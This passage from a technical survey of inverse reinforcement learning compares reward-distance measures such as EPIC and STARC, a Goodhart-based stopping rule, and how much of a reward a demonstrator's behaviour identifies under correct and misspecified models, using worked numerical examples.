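| STARC | 0.856 |
| STARC with $L_1$ (sums of absolute values) | 0.873 |

The STARC standardisation did better than EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of scaling and distance, and was used in eight of the ten best measures. The choices of scaling and distance also matter, especially with EPIC's standardisation, which had a correlation with regret of only 0.052 when combined with versions of the maximum norm.

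This experiment did not test the theorems directly, because it measured regret only for optimal policies, while soundness and completeness concern every switch between policies. The correlation shows that STARC also predicts this narrower kind of loss when rewards are random, but it may not do so for rewards like D, which are far from the true reward but have the same best policy.

A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm that must reach a target. Its states are continuous, and the distance can only be estimated from samples. Without halving, distances run from 0 to 2. The estimated distances from the true reward were 0.90 for a shaped copy of it, 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward's negative. The order is as expected, but the shaped copy should be at 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise inflates the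 estimates, because the calculation adds up absolute values. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the estimate for the negative is below the correct value of 2. All of these results would fit if noise in both rewards weakened any correlation between them and so pulled every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

### When few transitions are on record

EPIC needs rewards for transitions throughout the state space, but people often don't have them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid. If every cell could lead to every other, there would be at least 10,000 transitions. An agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can produce fewer than 400. The other transitions may have unknown or undefined rewards, which distorts the averages that EPIC subtracts. DARD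 relies on more realistic transitions but remains sensitive to missing ones.

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) adds further averages to the standardisation so that it works on samples from many different distributions. It was tested in seven domains, including StarCraft II and the hospital records of MIMIC-IV. One experiment used IRL to learn rewards from the behaviour of different agents, then classified each reward by its nearest neighbours. Under SRRD, rewards from the same agent were closer together, and rewards from different agents further apart, than under earlier distances. This helps to tell agents apart, but it does not bound the loss from optimising a learned reward.

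Nyanhongo and colleagues do not adopt STARC because its usual standardisation requires the value of a policy in every state. Computing this can take about as much work as finding a good policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues had already argued that any fixed policy works, even a random one, and that its value can be estimated wherever reinforcement learning is possible. STARC also ignores impossible transitions by construction, which avoids one of the two causes of sparsity, but it is still affected by the other, having too few samples of possible transitions.

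### Choosing the distance by the use

Lazzati and Metelli do not look for a single distance. In their framework, one first specifies what the reward is for and then measures the loss in that use. For planning, with $r$ as the learned reward and $r'$ as the true one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}(r, r') = \max_\pi J_{r'}(\pi) - \min_{\pi \text{ optimal under } r} J_{r'}(\pi).$$

One distance between the two rewards is the true return lost by following the worst policy that is optimal under the learned reward. It is 0 whenever the two rewards have the same optimal policies. Another, used for comparing behaviours, is the largest difference between the two rewards' returns over all policies. Episodes have a fixed number of steps. With a single step, the three-action example gives the following distances from the true reward.

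| Measure | D | E | Half the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ distance | 1.27 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| STARC | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Planning loss | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Largest difference in return | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The measure in the last row treats a reward and half that reward as different because it is meant for people who want to know how much better one behaviour is than another, not just which is better.

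The planning loss is not a distance in the usual sense because it is not symmetric. If the learned reward is (1, 0.9, 0) and the true one is (1, 1, 0), the loss is 0, but if the two are swapped, it is 0.1. The loss also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. Lazzati and Metelli show this by halving a reward, which halves the losses measured under it.

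Dividing by the range of returns would fix their example, but no formula can fix the problem in general. Suppose a symmetric distance satisfied the triangle inequality and bounded the regret of optimal policies from above and below. By the lower bound, the distance between OPT-equivalent rewards would be 0. The distance between $(1, 1-\varepsilon, 0)$ and $(1-\varepsilon, 1, 0)$ would be tiny for small $\varepsilon$, since optimizing one instead of the other gives a regret of only $\varepsilon$. These rewards are OPT-equivalent to $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ respectively, so by the triangle inequality the distance between those two would also be tiny. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, that distance would have to be 0. But the optimal policy for either of them gets the lowest possible return under the other, which contradicts the upper bound. A graded version of OPT-equivalence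 must therefore lack some property that STARC has.

For a given loss, Lazzati and Metelli recommend the output with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit the data. This output can be a reward that does not fit the data. For example, if the only rewards that fit give three actions the values (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), planning with either one risks a loss of 1, while planning with a reward that makes the third action uniquely best risks only 0.5.

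They also simulated a driver, Alice, on a three-lane road with various objects. From one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories, their algorithm estimated how much she preferred keeping right to keeping left. The true value was 0.39. Under the rewards that fitted the data, the value ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary fitting reward could have led to an error of 1.64.

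### Using the angle to decide when to stop

An optimiser can also use a bound on the distance to determine when to stop. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the angle between two rewards after removing the parts that do not affect how policies compare. This angle is a STARC distance, and it is 0 exactly when the rewards are ORD-equivalent. In the three-action example, the true reward is 110° from D and 10° from E.

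Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in grids, random environments and trees, with up to 512 states. In each run they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward, and placed ten proxies on the line between them. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard by gradually making a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy less random. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. This figure depends on how far apart the rewards were, so it is not an estimate for learned rewards in general.

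The occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and an optimiser that raises the proxy return as fast as possible moves through it in straight segments. If the angle between the rewards is below 90°, the true return rises at first. When the path reaches a face, the optimiser has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true return.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping method that provably avoids this fall. If the angle between the rewards is at most $\theta$, a step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy is at an angle of at most $\varphi + \theta$ to the true reward. The step therefore cannot lower the true return if $\varphi + \theta \le 90°$. Equivalently, the proxy return must rise, per unit of distance moved, by at least $\sin\theta$ times the length of the projected proxy. The optimiser stops when its next step would not meet this condition.

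Suppose E is the proxy and the optimiser starts from a policy that chooses all three actions equally often. It first moves probability away from right until the policy chooses left 47% of the time and middle 53%. E rises by 0.78 per unit of distance, measured in action probabilities, and the true average rises from 0.63 to 0.95. To raise E further, the optimiser must move probability from left to middle, which would raise E by only 0.07 per unit and lower the true average to 0.90. With $\theta$ at 10.4°, the threshold is 0.14, so the optimiser stops before this second move.

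The method requires a bound on the angle, which the learned reward alone does not provide. A cautious bound can also make the agent stop too early. If E were the true reward, stopping there would lose 0.05. With D as the proxy, the angle exceeds 90° and no step is guaranteed to be safe, so the agent would stay at its initial true average of 0.63. If it optimised D anyway, the true average would first fall to 0.53 and then rise to 1, the maximum.

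## What a demonstrator's behaviour can reveal

A distance compares two known rewards, but an analyst who runs IRL has only the demonstrator's behaviour. If the analyst has unlimited data, and so knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, and assumes the right behavioural model, how much of the reward can the analyst determine?

Write $f(R)$ for the behaviour that the model predicts under reward $R$. The model's ambiguity groups together rewards with the same $f(R)$, and the model suffices for an equivalence relation $\equiv$ if

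$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad R_1 \equiv R_2 .$$

A single pair of non-equivalent rewards with the same behaviour is enough for the model to fail.

### Demonstrators who make no mistakes

An optimal demonstrator who shows every optimal action reveals the set of optimal actions in each state. These sets define the OPT class, so the demonstrator's behaviour identifies the class but cannot distinguish between reward functions within it.

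It therefore fails the test for ORD-equivalence in every environment larger than one state with two actions. In the three-action example, an optimal demonstrator always chooses left under both the true reward, (1, 0.9, 0), and D, (1, 0, 0.9). The exceptions are the few OPT classes that contain only one ranking, such as the class of $-$A.

Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity causes no problems for any of the three standard models as long as the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. For optimal demonstrators, this is true only if someone optimises the learned reward fully, because D fits the demonstrator above but is unsafe to optimise partway.

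Ties cause another problem if the demonstrator shows only some of its optimal actions. Suppose it goes in both states. This is optimal under $-$C′, where going is the only optimal action in each state, but also under $-$A, where staying in $s_1$ is equally good. A demonstrator with reward $-$A that breaks the tie by going behaves exactly like one with reward $-$C′, so the behaviour does not identify even the OPT class. The same behaviour is also optimal under $-$C and under the zero reward.

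The analyst can still choose safely among these four by picking $-$C′, since going in both states is optimal under all of them.

If each state has a unique optimal action, a reward function that gives these actions the same positive reward and all others 0 makes them optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) suggests that any positive rewards will do, but this can fail if they differ between states. Suppose going from $s_1$ to $s_2$ earns 1, staying in $s_2$ earns 0.01, and the other two actions earn 0. The best action in $s_2$ is then to go back to $s_1$ and collect the 1 again, although the rewards were meant to make staying optimal.

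### What mistakes reveal

Boltzmann-rational demonstrators take worse actions less often, and how much less often depends on how much worse they are. Taking the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula for two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = \beta\,\bigl(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b)\bigr),$$

because the denominator is the same for both and cancels. If $a$ is the most frequent action in $s$, it is also optimal, and the difference on the right is the penalty $\delta(s,b)$. So with $\beta$ known,

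$$\delta(s,b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(\max_a \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s)\Bigr).$$

These penalties are what OPT-equivalence leaves free. An optimal demonstrator never takes a penalised action, so its behaviour is the same whether the penalty is 0.1 or 5 million. With $\beta = 1$, the three OPT-equivalent rewards A, B and B′ lead to different behaviour:

| Demonstrator | Goes from $s_1$ | Stays in $s_2$ |
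|---|---|---|
| Optimal, under A, B or B′ | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann, under A | 62% | 82% |
| Boltzmann, under B | 99.3% | 73% |
| Boltzmann, under B′ | 73% | 99.3% |

Under A, the log-odds are 0.5 in $s_1$ and 1.5 in $s_2$, which are the two penalties that reward A imposes.

Every reward has expected values of the form $\psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(S')] - \delta(s,a)$, where $\psi$ is its optimal value function. The policy determines $\delta$ but not $\psi$, because adding the same number to every $Q^*$ value in a state leaves the choice probabilities there unchanged. The rewards that fit the policy are therefore those with the same $\delta$ and any $\psi$, so they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

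This is finer than ORD-equivalence, because positive scaling is missing from the list. Doubling reward A doubles its penalties, so a demonstrator with the same $\beta$ makes fewer mistakes. In the plane of rewards, an ORD class is a ray from the origin, and a Boltzmann policy with known $\beta$ identifies one point on it. If $\beta$ is unknown, a demonstrator with twice the reward and half the $\beta$ behaves identically, so the behaviour identifies only the ray, which is the ORD class. The same trade-off exists in the MCE model, where *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* fixes the units of reward by setting the weight of the entropy bonus to 1.

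This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of unlimited data. With $\beta = 10$, a demonstrator under reward A makes a mistake in $s_1$ about once in 150 visits and in $s_2$ about once in 3.3 million. A realistic record would contain no mistakes in $s_2$, and the analyst would learn only that the penalty there is not small. For MCE demonstrators whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the squared error of the estimated weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. But the paper's error measure counts errors in the weights according to how strongly they affect behaviour, so a large error in the penalty for a mistake that almost never happens adds little to the total.

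Mistakes also take the demonstrator to states that an optimal one avoids. A demonstrator who takes every action with positive probability eventually visits every state it can reach. Cao and colleagues use this to show that, if every state is accessible from every other, one long recording is enough to estimate the policy. The analyst calculates the fraction of visits to each state in which the demonstrator takes each action, and these fractions converge to the policy's probabilities as the recording gets longer.

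### All the rewards that fit an MCE policy

The same inversion works for the MCE model. Let $V^S(s)$ be the smoothed maximum of the soft Q-values in $s$. The MCE policy then satisfies $\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q^S(s,a) - V^S(s)$. Since $Q^S(s,a)$ is the expected reward plus $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^S(S')]$, rearranging gives

$$\bar R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}[v(S')], \qquad v = V^S .$$

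Cao and colleagues prove that $v$ can be any function of the state. For each choice of $v$, the formula gives exactly one reward that produces the policy $\pi$, and $v$ is its smoothed value function. We can check this by setting $Q^S(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The smoothed maximum over actions is then $v(s) + \alpha \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities add up to 1. So this choice satisfies the equation for $Q^S$, which has only one solution.

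Counting dimensions gives the same answer. A reward on states and actions has $|S||A|$ numbers, but a policy has only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent probabilities, since those in each state must sum to 1. That leaves $|S|$ numbers free, one value of $v$ for each state. Cao and colleagues consider only rewards on states and actions. If the reward may also depend on the next state, the formula determines its average over next states, and redistribution accounts for the remaining ambiguity. The MCE and Boltzmann models thus have the same ambiguity, although they predict different policies from the same reward.

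Because $v$ is unknown, the demonstrator's behaviour does not separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to later. Setting $v = 0$ gives the logarithmic reward, $\alpha \log \pi$, which explains the behaviour entirely by immediate reward. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy IRL methods in effect make this choice and so treat the demonstrator as myopic. The choice does not change the ranking of policies in the environment where the data were collected.

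### How economists pick one reward

Economists reached this result earlier. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that choice probabilities in dynamic discrete choice determine the reward up to a term of the same shaping form. Economists usually report a single reward, which requires a normalisation, a convention that selects one member of the class.

The classic convention fixes the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action. An analyst might assign 0 to doing nothing, for instance. Setting $\bar R(s,a_s) = 0$ for the anchor action $a_s$ turns the formula into

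$$v(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a_s)}[v(S')] - \alpha \log \pi(a_s \mid s),$$

a linear equation for each state. Together they have exactly one solution, because $\gamma$ is below 1, and $v$ then gives the reward of every other action. *Efficient Inference* generalises this to fixing the average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy. Averaging over all actions equally, for example, gives the convention that rewards in each state sum to zero.

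Here are four rewards that fit the MCE demonstrator from the two-state environment, with $\alpha = 1$.

| Convention | Stay in $s_1$ | Go from $s_1$ | Stay in $s_2$ | Go from $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v = 0$ | −0.88 | −0.53 | −0.23 | −1.58 |
| Going is worth 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Staying is worth 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Rewards in each state sum to 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.625 |

If going is the anchor, the result is reward A, the true reward, because going is worth 0 under A. If staying is the anchor, the result is the earlier shaped version of A. All four rank policies alike. Kang stresses that an anchor is a normalisation and does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is right, but the numbers in the third row still misstate what this demonstrator is rewarded for, and no data from this environment would reveal the error.

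Many questions can be answered without a normalisation. *Efficient Inference* proves that the logarithmic reward gives the correct difference in return between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. In the example, "go, then stay" returns $-0.76$ under the logarithmic reward and "always go" returns $-1.76$, a difference of 1, which is the same as under A. The logarithmic reward also correctly predicts what the agent would do if some actions were no longer available, for example if a physician could no longer offer a particular treatment. The paper derives confidence intervals for such quantities, which flexible IRL methods generally lack.

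Restricting the form of the reward also narrows the class. Kang shows that a reward that depends only on the state is identified up to a constant if the transitions rule out every non-constant potential. Behaviour can refute the assumption that the reward has this form. In the two-state environment, such a reward would be the same for both actions in a state. The same two destinations are available from each state, so the demonstrator should end up in $s_2$ equally often from either. Instead, it ends up there with probability 0.59 from $s_1$ and 0.79 from $s_2$.

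Adversarial IRL relies on this restriction. The method trains a reward function alongside a classifier that distinguishes expert from imitated behaviour. Kang shows that even perfect training yields only $\log \pi$, which one could have estimated directly from the data. Recovering a reward from $\log \pi$ also requires deterministic transitions and a condition on how states connect.

### Continuous actions

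The results so far assume finitely many states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend them to continuous states and actions, in episodes with a fixed number of steps. In this setting, the reward can be identified only up to shaping and arbitrary changes on null sets, which are sets of states and actions that the demonstrator has probability 0 of encountering.

The reward can still affect behaviour where a recording has no data. An MCE demonstrator gives every action positive probability density, so all MCE demonstrators in an environment have the same null sets, whatever their rewards. In a finite environment, only unreachable states are null. With continuous actions, any single exact value is null too. A driver who chooses a steering angle from a continuous range has probability 0 of choosing exactly 12 degrees, so a reward of 1,000 for that angle alone has no effect on the driver's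 behaviour.

But the spike would make an agent that maximises the reward without an entropy bonus steer at exactly 12 degrees every time. So in continuous spaces, two rewards can fit the same MCE policy and have different optimal policies, which cannot happen in a finite environment. Requiring the reward to vary continuously with the steering angle would rule out the spike.

### Rewards that change over time

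If the reward can change at each step, an episode of $T$ steps leaves $T|S|$ numbers undetermined instead of $|S|$. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour by assuming that the true one is simple in one of two senses.

One assumption is that the reward changes rarely. The algorithm for this case works backwards from the final step, extends an interval for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy throughout, and then starts a new one. It runs in polynomial time and provably finds a fitting reward with the fewest possible changes. The other assumption is that the rewards at different times are mixtures of a few features, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. If each column of a matrix holds the reward at one time step, the number of features needed is the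 rank of the matrix. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the method minimises a convex substitute.

Neither assumption improves a policy computed for the same environment, since all the rewards that fit the demonstrator's behaviour rank policies the same way. The assumptions help with interpretation if the true reward is simple.

For example, when a task has a deadline, assuming that the reward stays constant over time lets us infer more about it from behaviour. If an MCE demonstrator acts under reward A with $\alpha = 1$, it has no future to consider on the last step, so it chooses evenly in $s_1$ and stays in $s_2$ with probability 0.73. This reveals that the two actions in $s_1$ have the same reward and that the reward for staying in $s_2$ is 1 higher than for going, but not how the rewards in the two states compare. One step earlier, the demonstrator goes from $s_1$ with probability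 0.58. Since the two actions in $s_1$ still have the same reward, this preference must come from the higher value of $s_2$, and its size determines the difference in value between the states. The reward is then known up to a constant added to all rewards. If the reward could change between the two steps, a higher reward for going on the earlier step would explain the behaviour equally well.

### Demonstrators who discount differently

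All of this assumes exponential discounting, which applies the same factor $\gamma$ to every step of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls steeply over the first steps of delay and more slowly later. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better, and they studied demonstrators who discount this way in a separate 2025 paper.

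A simple version gives the present step a weight of 1, the next step 0.25, and each later step half the weight of the one before. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state environment applies these weights afresh at every step and correctly predicts its own future behaviour. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, and an analyst sees it choose between its two actions with equal probability in both states.

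With exponential discounting, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who flips coins everywhere must have a reward under which all policies tie. Here the behaviour also fits reward F, which gives $-1$ for staying in $s_1$, $-3$ for going from it, 5 for staying in $s_2$ and 7 for going from it. If the agent goes on flipping coins, its rewards from $s_1$ onward, halved at each step, add up to 0, and those from $s_2$ onward to 8. The values of the actions are then:

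| State | Stay | Go |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | −1 + 0.25 × 0 = −1 | −3 + 0.25 × 8 = −1 |
| $s_2$ | 5 + 0.25 × 8 = 7 | 7 + 0.25 × 0 = 7 |

Both actions tie in both states, so the model predicts that the demonstrator chooses each with equal probability. The same calculation, with all signs reversed, gives the same prediction for $-$F. But with the demonstrator's own weights at the start, "go, then stay" returns $-0.5$ under F and "always stay" returns $-1.5$. Under $-$F, the returns are 0.5 and 1.5. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so the best policies under one are the worst under the other. The behaviour therefore identifies neither the ORD class nor the OPT class, even though the analyst knows the weights and has unlimited data.

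The analyst can work out from the policy how much the demonstrator would gain or lose by departing from it once. With exponential discounting, the difference in return between any two policies is a weighted sum of such gains and losses, so they determine the whole ranking. This inference fails when the demonstrator evaluates a choice differently depending on how far ahead the choice is. Under F, an agent in $s_2$ is indifferent between staying and going. One step earlier, it would compare the same two actions with weights that halve at each step, which makes staying worth $5 + 0.5 \times 8 = 9$ and going worth 7. It would then prefer its later self to stay, but its behaviour in $s_2$ does not show this preference.

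Behaviour still determines how the demonstrator compares actions when choosing, given what it will do later. If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, the difference between their rewards follows from how often the demonstrator takes each. As before, one number per state remains free, but changing those numbers is no longer potential shaping. In the example, the rewards that fit the coin flips are $cF + k$, where $k$ is any constant and $c$ can be positive, zero or negative.

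## When the demonstrator does not behave as assumed

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows how the demonstrator's policy follows from its reward. Nobody knows this for human demonstrators. Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and colleagues, who found observable differences between human data and data simulated with the standard models. In practice the analyst's model will be wrong, so the analyst needs to know which errors are harmless.

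Let $f$ be the model the analyst assumes and $g$ the way the demonstrator really behaves. Both turn a reward into a policy. If the true reward is $R^*$, an analyst with unlimited data sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and picks a reward $R_H$ that would explain it if $f$ were right, so that $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$, relative to an equivalence relation $\equiv$, if for all rewards

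$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad R_1 \equiv R_2 .$$

In words, every reward the analyst might learn is equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is.

The definition has three side conditions. The assumed model $f$ must differ from the true model $g$, since otherwise nothing is misspecified. It must be able to produce every policy that $g$ produces, because it is unclear what an algorithm would do with a policy its model rules out. And $f$ must suffice for $\equiv$, so that the analyst would learn an equivalent reward if $f$ were right. Without this last condition, $f$ could meet the definition even if it predicted the same behaviour for two rewards that are not equivalent, just because $g$ never produces that behaviour.

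### Which demonstrators a model tolerates

Nobody could check every possible $g$ against this definition, but a lemma makes that unnecessary. If $f$ suffices for $\equiv$, then $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ exactly when $g$ differs from $f$ and

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for all } R,$$

where $t$ is some function that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. The demonstrator must therefore behave just as the model predicts for a reward equivalent to its own.

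To see why, suppose $g(R) = f(t(R))$. The analyst picks a reward $R_H$ with $f(R_H) = f(t(R))$. Because $f$ suffices, $R_H$ is equivalent to $t(R)$, which is equivalent to $R$. For the converse, suppose $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$, and let $t(R)$ be any reward the analyst might learn from $g(R)$. Then $f(t(R)) = g(R)$ because the learned reward fits the policy, and $t(R) \equiv R$ because $f$ is robust.

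A coarser relation gives $t$ more freedom, so the model tolerates more demonstrators. Under ORD, $t$ can only shape, redistribute and scale the reward. Only scaling changes a Boltzmann policy, and it has the same effect as changing $\beta$. In this case, an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate only Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with a different $\beta$.

Under OPT, $t$ can also change the penalties to any other positive numbers. The log-odds of a Boltzmann policy are $\beta$ times the penalties, so changing the penalties can produce any policy that gives the optimal actions in each state the same probability and every other action a lower but positive one. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model tolerates exactly the demonstrators who always behave this way, whatever formula they follow.

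### Four demonstrators with the same reward

Suppose an environment has one state and three actions with true rewards (2, 1, 0), and the analyst assumes $\beta = 1$. The future is the same after every action, so each action's learned reward is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant. The table uses the constant that makes the lowest learned reward 0.

| Demonstrator | Left | Middle | Right | Learned reward |
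|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, $\beta = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Boltzmann, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| Not Boltzmann, actions in the right order | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | (0.92, 0.41, 0) |
| Not Boltzmann, actions in the wrong order | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | (0.92, 0, 0.41) |

Assuming the wrong temperature only halves the learned reward. The demonstrator in the last row perhaps confuses right with left more easily than middle with left, and the analyst identifies the best action correctly but ranks the other two in the wrong order. Like D, this learned reward is safe to optimise fully but not partway, because moving from middle to right raises it by 0.41 but lowers the true reward by 1, which is half the true reward's range.

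The demonstrator in the third row chooses better actions more often, but the learned reward is still not ORD-equivalent to the true one. The learned reward for middle is 44% of the way from the reward for right to the reward for left, instead of halfway. Under the true reward, always choosing middle is as good as tossing a coin between left and right, but under the learned reward the coin toss is better. ORD-equivalence also fails in the last row, where the STARC distance from the true reward is 0.47, compared with only 0.03 here.

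### How a tolerated demonstrator may vary

Under ORD, the temperature can depend on the reward in any way, provided it is the same in every state. For example, the demonstrator may take more care when more is at stake. Suppose instead that a demonstrator with reward A has $\beta = 4$ in $s_1$ and $\beta = 1$ in $s_2$, and the analyst assumes $\beta = 1$ throughout. The analyst then infers a penalty of 2 instead of 0.5 for staying in $s_1$, and the correct penalty of 1.5 for going from $s_2$. Under the inferred reward, always staying falls short of the best return by 4 and always going by 1, although the two policies tie under reward A. The analyst still infers the correct optimal policy, because the demonstrator still chooses the better action more often in both states.

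OPT-robustness requires the most frequent action to be optimal in every state, and people's habits can violate this. If a driver usually takes the slower road at one junction out of habit, the analyst will conclude that the driver prefers that road.

The demonstrator must also take tied optimal actions equally often, or the analyst will conclude that only the most frequent one is optimal. This error puts the learned reward in a different OPT class but does not harm anyone who optimises the reward fully. The theorem also excludes demonstrators who never take some action, since the Boltzmann model cannot produce their policies. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would treat such an action as very rare.

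A wrong model cannot make up for behaviour that carries too little information about the reward. Suppose the analyst assumes $f$ but the demonstrator follows $g$. If $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the analyst sees the same policy under both rewards, and the learned reward can be equivalent to both only if they are equivalent to each other. So $f$ can be robust to misspecification with $g$ only if $g$ produces the same policy only for equivalent rewards. The hyperbolic discounter who flips coins under both $F$ and $-F$ fails this condition under both OPT and ORD, so no model is robust to misspecification with it under either.

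### Maximal causal entropy demonstrators and learners

A Boltzmann-based analyst does not tolerate every MCE demonstrator, even under OPT, because an MCE demonstrator may take a suboptimal action most often. Consider a reward in the two-state environment that gives $-0.1$ for staying in $s_1$, $-5$ for going from $s_2$, and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy is to go from $s_1$ and then stay in $s_2$. With $\alpha = 1$, however, the MCE demonstrator stays in $s_1$ 58% of the time. If it goes to $s_2$, the $-5$ reward for leaving makes it almost always stay there, so it gets almost no entropy bonus. Staying in $s_1$ lowers its reward by only 0.1 and gives it another nearly even choice on the next step.

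The analyst concludes that staying is optimal in $s_1$. An agent that optimises the learned reward therefore stays there forever and gets a return of $-0.2$ instead of 0. OPT-equivalence has failed, but the loss is small in this case, at 6% of the range of returns, which is 3.33.

For an analyst who assumes the MCE model, the result under ORD is the same as for Boltzmann rationality, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. The model tolerates only a wrong weight on the entropy bonus, and that weight may depend on the reward. Under OPT, by the lemma, the demonstrator's policy must be the MCE policy of some reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward. Skalse and Abate do not state this as a theorem because they see no way to express it as an intuitive property of the demonstrator.

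One can at least test whether an MCE-based analyst would infer the correct optimal actions from a given policy $\pi$. The rewards that explain $\pi$ under the MCE model all rank policies as the logarithmic reward $\log \pi$ does, so the analyst is correct only if the same actions are optimal under $\log \pi$ and the true reward. An optimal action can fail this test even if the demonstrator chooses it most often. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator stays in $s_1$ 55% of the time and in $s_2$ 99% of the time, and staying is optimal in both states under its reward. Under $\log \pi$, staying in $s_1$ forever returns $-1.20$, while going to $s_2$ and staying there returns $-0.81$, so the analyst wrongly concludes that leaving $s_1$ is optimal.

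Skalse and Abate place the MCE model somewhere between the Boltzmann and optimality models in robustness, but their theorems do not show that it is less robust than the Boltzmann model. The MCE and Boltzmann models have the same ambiguity, so for any given true reward, each tolerates one policy for every possible choice of penalties. These policies are simpler to describe for the Boltzmann model.

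### Why the optimality model tolerates nothing

The assumption that the demonstrator is optimal is not robust to any misspecification under either relation. Under ORD, even a correct assumption is not enough to recover how the reward orders policies, except with one state and two actions. Under OPT, it is enough to recover the optimal policies if the demonstrator shows all its optimal actions.

The coarser relation, which makes the Boltzmann model so tolerant, does not help here because, under OPT, $t$ can replace a reward only with another that has the same optimal actions. An optimal demonstrator behaves identically under both rewards, so $f(t(R))$ always equals $f(R)$, and the only demonstrator that meets the lemma's condition is the one the analyst assumed.

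In the two-state environment, an optimal demonstrator can show nine combinations of actions, one for each OPT class. Any departure from the predicted combination therefore leads the analyst to infer a different class. If going is the only optimal action in $s_1$ and the demonstrator sometimes stays by mistake, the analyst will conclude that both actions are optimal. A Boltzmann policy also reveals the sizes of the penalties, which a demonstrator can distort without changing the class.

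A model that suffices for a relation tolerates no misspecification exactly when its ambiguity equals the relation. If the model separates some equivalent rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, it tolerates at least the demonstrator who acts under $R_1$ as the model predicts for $R_2$, and vice versa, and otherwise follows the model. Robustness depends on how much more the behaviour reveals than the analyst needs to know. For the Boltzmann model, this is a lot under OPT and very little under ORD, where the only extra information is the scale of the reward.

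### Why behaviour depends on the scale of the reward

The scale of the reward does not affect the ranking of policies, but it can affect the policy that a model of behaviour predicts. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model is continuous, meaning that small changes to the reward cause only small changes to the policy, its predictions must depend on scale unless it predicts the same policy for every reward.

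A continuous model that can produce every policy that gives each action positive probability must be sensitive to the scale of the reward. Suppose it ignored scale. Then the rewards $R$, $R/2$, $R/4$ and so on would all lead to the same policy. These rewards approach the zero reward, so by continuity the zero reward would lead to that policy too. Since this holds for every $R$, all rewards would lead to the same policy, and the model could not produce any other.

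If such a model also suffices for ORD, it separates some rewards that ORD counts as equivalent, so it must tolerate some misspecification. The tolerance for a wrong $\beta$ or $\alpha$ therefore follows from this general result and doesn't depend on the details of the two formulas. A continuous model could ignore scale except when the reward is close to zero, but Skalse and Abate consider this somewhat unnatural. The optimality model can ignore scale completely because it is not continuous. For example, left and middle are both optimal under rewards of (1, 1, 0), but only left is optimal under (1.001, 1, 0).

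### Slightly wrong policies

The results so far treat any learned reward that is not equivalent to the true one as a failure, however small the difference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the error by STARC distance. A model is $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if the learned reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with the side conditions adjusted to match.

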